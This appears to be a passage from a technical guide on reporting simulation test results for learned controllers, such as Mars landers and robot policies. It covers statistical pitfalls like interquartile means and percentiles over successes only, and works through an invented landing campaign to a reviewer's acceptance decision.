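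A simulator can consistently apply a success criterion that is wrong. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that five of a benchmark's 200 scenarios registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5 percent. The study dropped those five scenarios, checked a recording of every success and released the record of each run.

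*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026) points out that a 90 percent success rate with retries is not equivalent to 90 percent at the first attempt. A lander cannot retry, but a tester may want to repeat a descent in which the simulation software crashed. The report should list such descents, because the extreme conditions that crashed the software might also have crashed the lander.

Percentages without counts can make weak evidence look strong. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for flipping and serving a pancake. The first succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and the second in 11 of 17. They estimated an 11 percent chance that the second policy was better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, there would be almost no doubt that the first was better.

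The choice of simulator can affect a success rate as much as the choice of controller. In a survey, Abuelsamen cites a set of two-handed grasps that succeeded 54 percent of the time in one simulator and half as often in another, where the friction was also lower. Abuelsamen also found eight papers whose published code contained different values from the paper. One paper gave a weight for errors in an object's rotation, but its code set the error itself to zero. Such differences do not prove that the results are wrong, since code often changes after publication. Testers can avoid these mismatches by generating the report's tables from the campaign's configuration file.

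The choice of which score to report can change how algorithms rank. Some studies of game-playing algorithms report the highest score reached during training, while others report the score at the end. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) rescored the algorithm DER by its highest score during training, the method used for its rival CURL. DER then scored far above CURL's published results, although CURL had appeared better.

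A report should also specify what its seeds control, because some seeds don't affect training. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) runs each trained robot policy with three seeds that affect only the simulator and the policy's random choices. It warns readers not to treat the spread across the results as a confidence interval.

### The interquartile mean

To calculate an interquartile mean, the tester sorts the results, discards the best and worst quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose one controller lands at 1 metre per second in all 100 runs, while another does so in 80 runs but hits the ground at 30 metres per second in the other 20. Discarding the worst quarter removes all 20 crashes, so both controllers have an interquartile mean of 1 metre per second, even though the second controller's ordinary mean is 6.8 metres per second.

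Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for a different purpose, comparing training algorithms across many tasks with only 3 to 10 training runs per task. A few games with enormous scores can dominate the ordinary mean, while the median can stay the same even if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half of the games. The median also varied so much in their experiments that detecting a 10 percent improvement took 100 training runs, more than with the interquartile mean.

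The interquartile mean is a sensible measure for deciding which algorithm to develop further, since a bad training run wastes only computing time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it to keep a few unusually high game scores from inflating the average.

Even for this purpose, the discarded runs can matter. *SUN* (2026), a study of how learning agents explore, ranked one version of its method second by interquartile mean but fifth by median. That version had collapsed with some training seeds on the two hardest mazes, and the interquartile mean left those seeds out. A team that can train only once would want to know about those collapses.

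Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a performance profile, a curve that gives the share of runs above each possible score. It includes every run, so it suits a lander much better. The tester can plot the share of descents that exceed each touchdown speed on a logarithmic scale, so one crash in 10,000 is still visible.

### Percentiles over successful runs only

If success requires a miss distance of at most 16 units, no miss-distance percentile over successful runs can exceed 16, however bad the controller is. Chowdhury and Joshi point out this limitation in their own landing statistics. The 95th percentile was 13.1 units for their successful landings, but the 97th percentile over all flights was more than 16.

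Such figures can even improve as a controller gets worse. If some landings near the edge of the pad become misses, they drop out of the calculation and the 95th percentile falls.

The same problem affects quantities outside the criterion, such as fuel use. All 263 flights that emptied the tank failed, so fuel figures for successful flights exclude them. Those figures suggest an ample reserve, with 95 percent of successful flights using less than 227 of the rocket's 1,000 units.

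Statistics for successful runs alone are useful for measuring how well a controller performs when it succeeds. For example, Kress-Gazit and colleagues compare how smoothly two robot policies move in successful runs, and label the comparison clearly. The tester should report such figures next to the failure count and calculate the main percentiles over all runs. To include failures in those percentiles, the tester can rank a descent that never reaches the ground as worse than any landing.

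### Mean plus or minus standard deviation

The results of learned controllers often aren't normally distributed, so a mean and standard deviation don't describe them completely. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two algorithms 100 times each on 59 simulated tasks. Only about 32 percent of the resulting score distributions were statistically consistent with a normal distribution.

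In one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30 percent of the training runs failed and scored around zero, but the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include them. If 70 runs score 800 and 30 score zero, for example, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367. The range is then 193 to 927, which leaves out every failure, and no run scores near the mean.

A confidence interval for the mean is even less informative about crashes, because it measures only how precisely the tester knows the mean. It narrows with more runs, even if the landings vary as much as before. In the 2019 Mars landing study, the one-step policy's mean touchdown speed had a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.945 to 0.975 metres per second, although its worst landing was at 42.88 metres per second.

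Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which would include the failed pendulum runs. This range describes the variation in training results well, but it leaves out the worst 5 percent of runs. For a lander that may fail only once in 741 descents, the report also needs a higher percentile and the worst case.

### Describing the failed runs

Two controllers with similar success rates can fail for different reasons. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the second in 14. The first usually failed because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it early. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else.

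For this reason, they recommend that a report describe each common or surprising kind of failure, state how often it happened, and include pictures or video. A tool described in *SPECOLA* (2026) adds the signed margin for each requirement. In one bowl-stacking test, a benchmark gave all six of a policy's failed attempts the same score of 15 out of 100, but the margins showed that two of the attempts had failed in opposite ways.

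Grouping failures by the limit they broke is only a first step, because it doesn't explain why the limit was broken. Nearly all of Chowdhury and Joshi's failed flights missed the pad, and the weather data give a better idea of why. The most severe weather band had 17 percent of the flights but 60 percent of the failures. The 3 percent of flights with the strongest average winds accounted for 29 percent of the failures. In this simulator, stronger wind usually comes with more turbulence, noisier sensors and longer delays, so these figures alone do not identify the cause.

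To find out why a run failed, the tester can replay it with one condition returned to its nominal value. The replay requires a record of the random seed, every value drawn, the complete wind history, the type and starting time of any fault, and the software versions.

Take an invented campaign in which a learned lander controller fails in 12 of 20,000 dispersed descents without faults. A useful catalogue might look like this:

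| Failures | Shared conditions | Result | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Lander more than 4 percent too heavy, start more than 900 metres to one side | Touchdown at 2.3 to 31.4 metres per second | All land safely at nominal mass |
| 2 | Strong gust in the last three seconds | Tilt of 11 and 14 degrees | Both land safely without the gust |
| 1 | None found | Misses the target by 6.1 metres | Cause unknown |

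The full report would also give each run's inputs. For example, the worst landing might be run 8,412, which started 960 metres to the right of the target with a mass 4.6 percent above nominal.

Nine of these failures clearly cluster in descents that combine such a heavy lander with such a distant start. If the mass is equally likely to lie anywhere within 5 percent of nominal, and the start anywhere within 1 km to either side, only 1 percent of descents, or about 200, are in this group. The controller failed in about 4.5 percent of them. If the 12 failures were spread evenly over all the descents, we would expect 0.12 failures in this group.

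The 4.5 percent may be too high because the tester chose the region's boundaries after seeing the failures. Another 1,000 descents from the same region would give a fairer estimate. Searching through dozens of conditions will also turn up some patterns by chance, although a cluster this strong is very unlikely to be one of them.

### A complete set of results

The following campaign includes those 12 failures, and all its numbers are invented. The requirement is that the lander fail in at most 0.135 percent of flights, including flights with faults, at 10 percent consumer risk. Other details from the report are:

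- **Success criterion:** the Mars lander's limits of 5 metres, 2 metres per second, 10 degrees of tilt and 5 degrees per second of rotation. A lander still in the air after 120 seconds has failed.
- **Dispersions:** mass varies within 5 percent, from design estimates made before weighing. Thrust has a standard deviation of 1 percent, from test firings. Starting positions come from navigation analysis and winds from an atmosphere model.
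- **Training ranges:** the same as the dispersions, except that mass varied by only 4 percent.
- **Faults:** a weak thruster gives 50 to 90 percent of its commanded thrust in one flight in 500. Readings are wrong by up to 10 percent in one flight in 1,000, and arrive 0.4 to 2 seconds late in one flight in 2,000. These rates come from component tests. Each fault starts at a random moment, along with the usual dispersions.
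- **Selection:** the team trained five policies with different seeds and picked the best on a separate development set, where the other four failed in 0.1 to 1.9 percent of runs. An automatic search tuned the classical controller on the same set.
- **Software:** simulator version 3.2, with both controllers frozen before the test and flown through the same cases.

The nominal runs vary only the sensor noise. Touchdown speeds are in metres per second, and every run reached the ground. Each upper bound has 97.5 percent confidence. The bound on the 99th percentile is in brackets; with 2,000 runs, this bound is the 12th-highest speed.

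| Condition | Controller | Failures / runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Median speed | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Learned | 0 / 1,000 | 0.37 percent | 0.92 | 0.97 (0.98) | 1.01 |
| Nominal | Classical | 0 / 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 (0.50) | 0.52 |
| Dispersed, no fault | Learned | 12 / 20,000 | 0.105 | 0.97 | 1.31 (1.33) | 31.4 |
| Dispersed, no fault | Classical | 3 / 20,000 | 0.044 | 0.52 | 0.95 (0.97) | 2.4 |
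| Weak thruster | Learned | 30 / 2,000 | 2.1 | 1.04 | 2.3 (3.0) | 9.8 |
| Weak thruster | Classical | 920 / 2,000 | 48.2 | 1.88 | 24 (26) | 41 |
| Wrong readings | Learned | 16 / 2,000 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.52 (1.60) | 3.9 |
| Wrong readings | Classical | 44 / 2,000 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 2.6 (3.4) | 19 |
| Late readings | Learned | 240 / 2,000 | 13.5 | 1.41 | 7.4 (8.1) | 14.9 |
| Late readings | Classical | 720 / 2,000 | 38.2 | 0.79 | 13 (15) | 27 |

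### A reviewer's decision

The nominal rows need little attention because neither controller failed and both landed well within the speed limit, although the classical one landed at half the speed. The classical controller also did better in dispersed flights without faults, with 3 failures against 12, but it failed in almost half of the runs with a weak thruster.

To combine the rows, the reviewer weights each estimated failure rate by the probability of that condition in flight:

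learned: 0.9965 × 0.060 + 0.002 × 1.5 + 0.001 × 0.8 + 0.0005 × 12 = 0.070 percent

classical: 0.9965 × 0.015 + 0.002 × 46 + 0.001 × 2.2 + 0.0005 × 36 = 0.127 percent

Both estimates are below the limit of 0.135 percent, so both controllers would pass if the report left out the bounds. Weighting the upper bounds in the same way gives 0.117 percent for the learned controller and 0.162 percent for the classical one, so only the learned controller has met the requirement. Each total uses four bounds, each with a 2.5 percent risk of being too low, so the risk that a total is too low is at most 10 percent.

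The reviewer then looks into the landing at 31.4 metres per second. The failure catalogue lists it among nine failures of landers that were more than 4 percent too heavy, and the training range ended at 4 percent. About 2,000 of the dispersed runs had landers this heavy, so their failure rate was about 0.45 percent, more than three times the limit. The team will build one lander and weigh it before launch, so if it is this heavy, the failure rate averaged over all possible masses is the wrong figure to use.

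The other landers make up 90 percent of the draws. Even if every failure had been theirs, the bound on their failure rate would be

0.117 / 0.9 = 0.130 percent

which is still within the limit. It would rise to 0.134 percent if weak thrusters were twice as common as the component tests suggest.

The reviewer accepts this learned controller for a lander up to 4 percent heavier than planned. If the lander is heavier than that, the team has to retrain the policy on a wider range of masses and test it on new runs. The reviewer does not accept the classical controller on this evidence, but that result depends heavily on the thruster fault rate. If further component tests show that the rate is one flight in 1,000, the classical controller's bound would fall to 0.114 percent and the controller would pass too.
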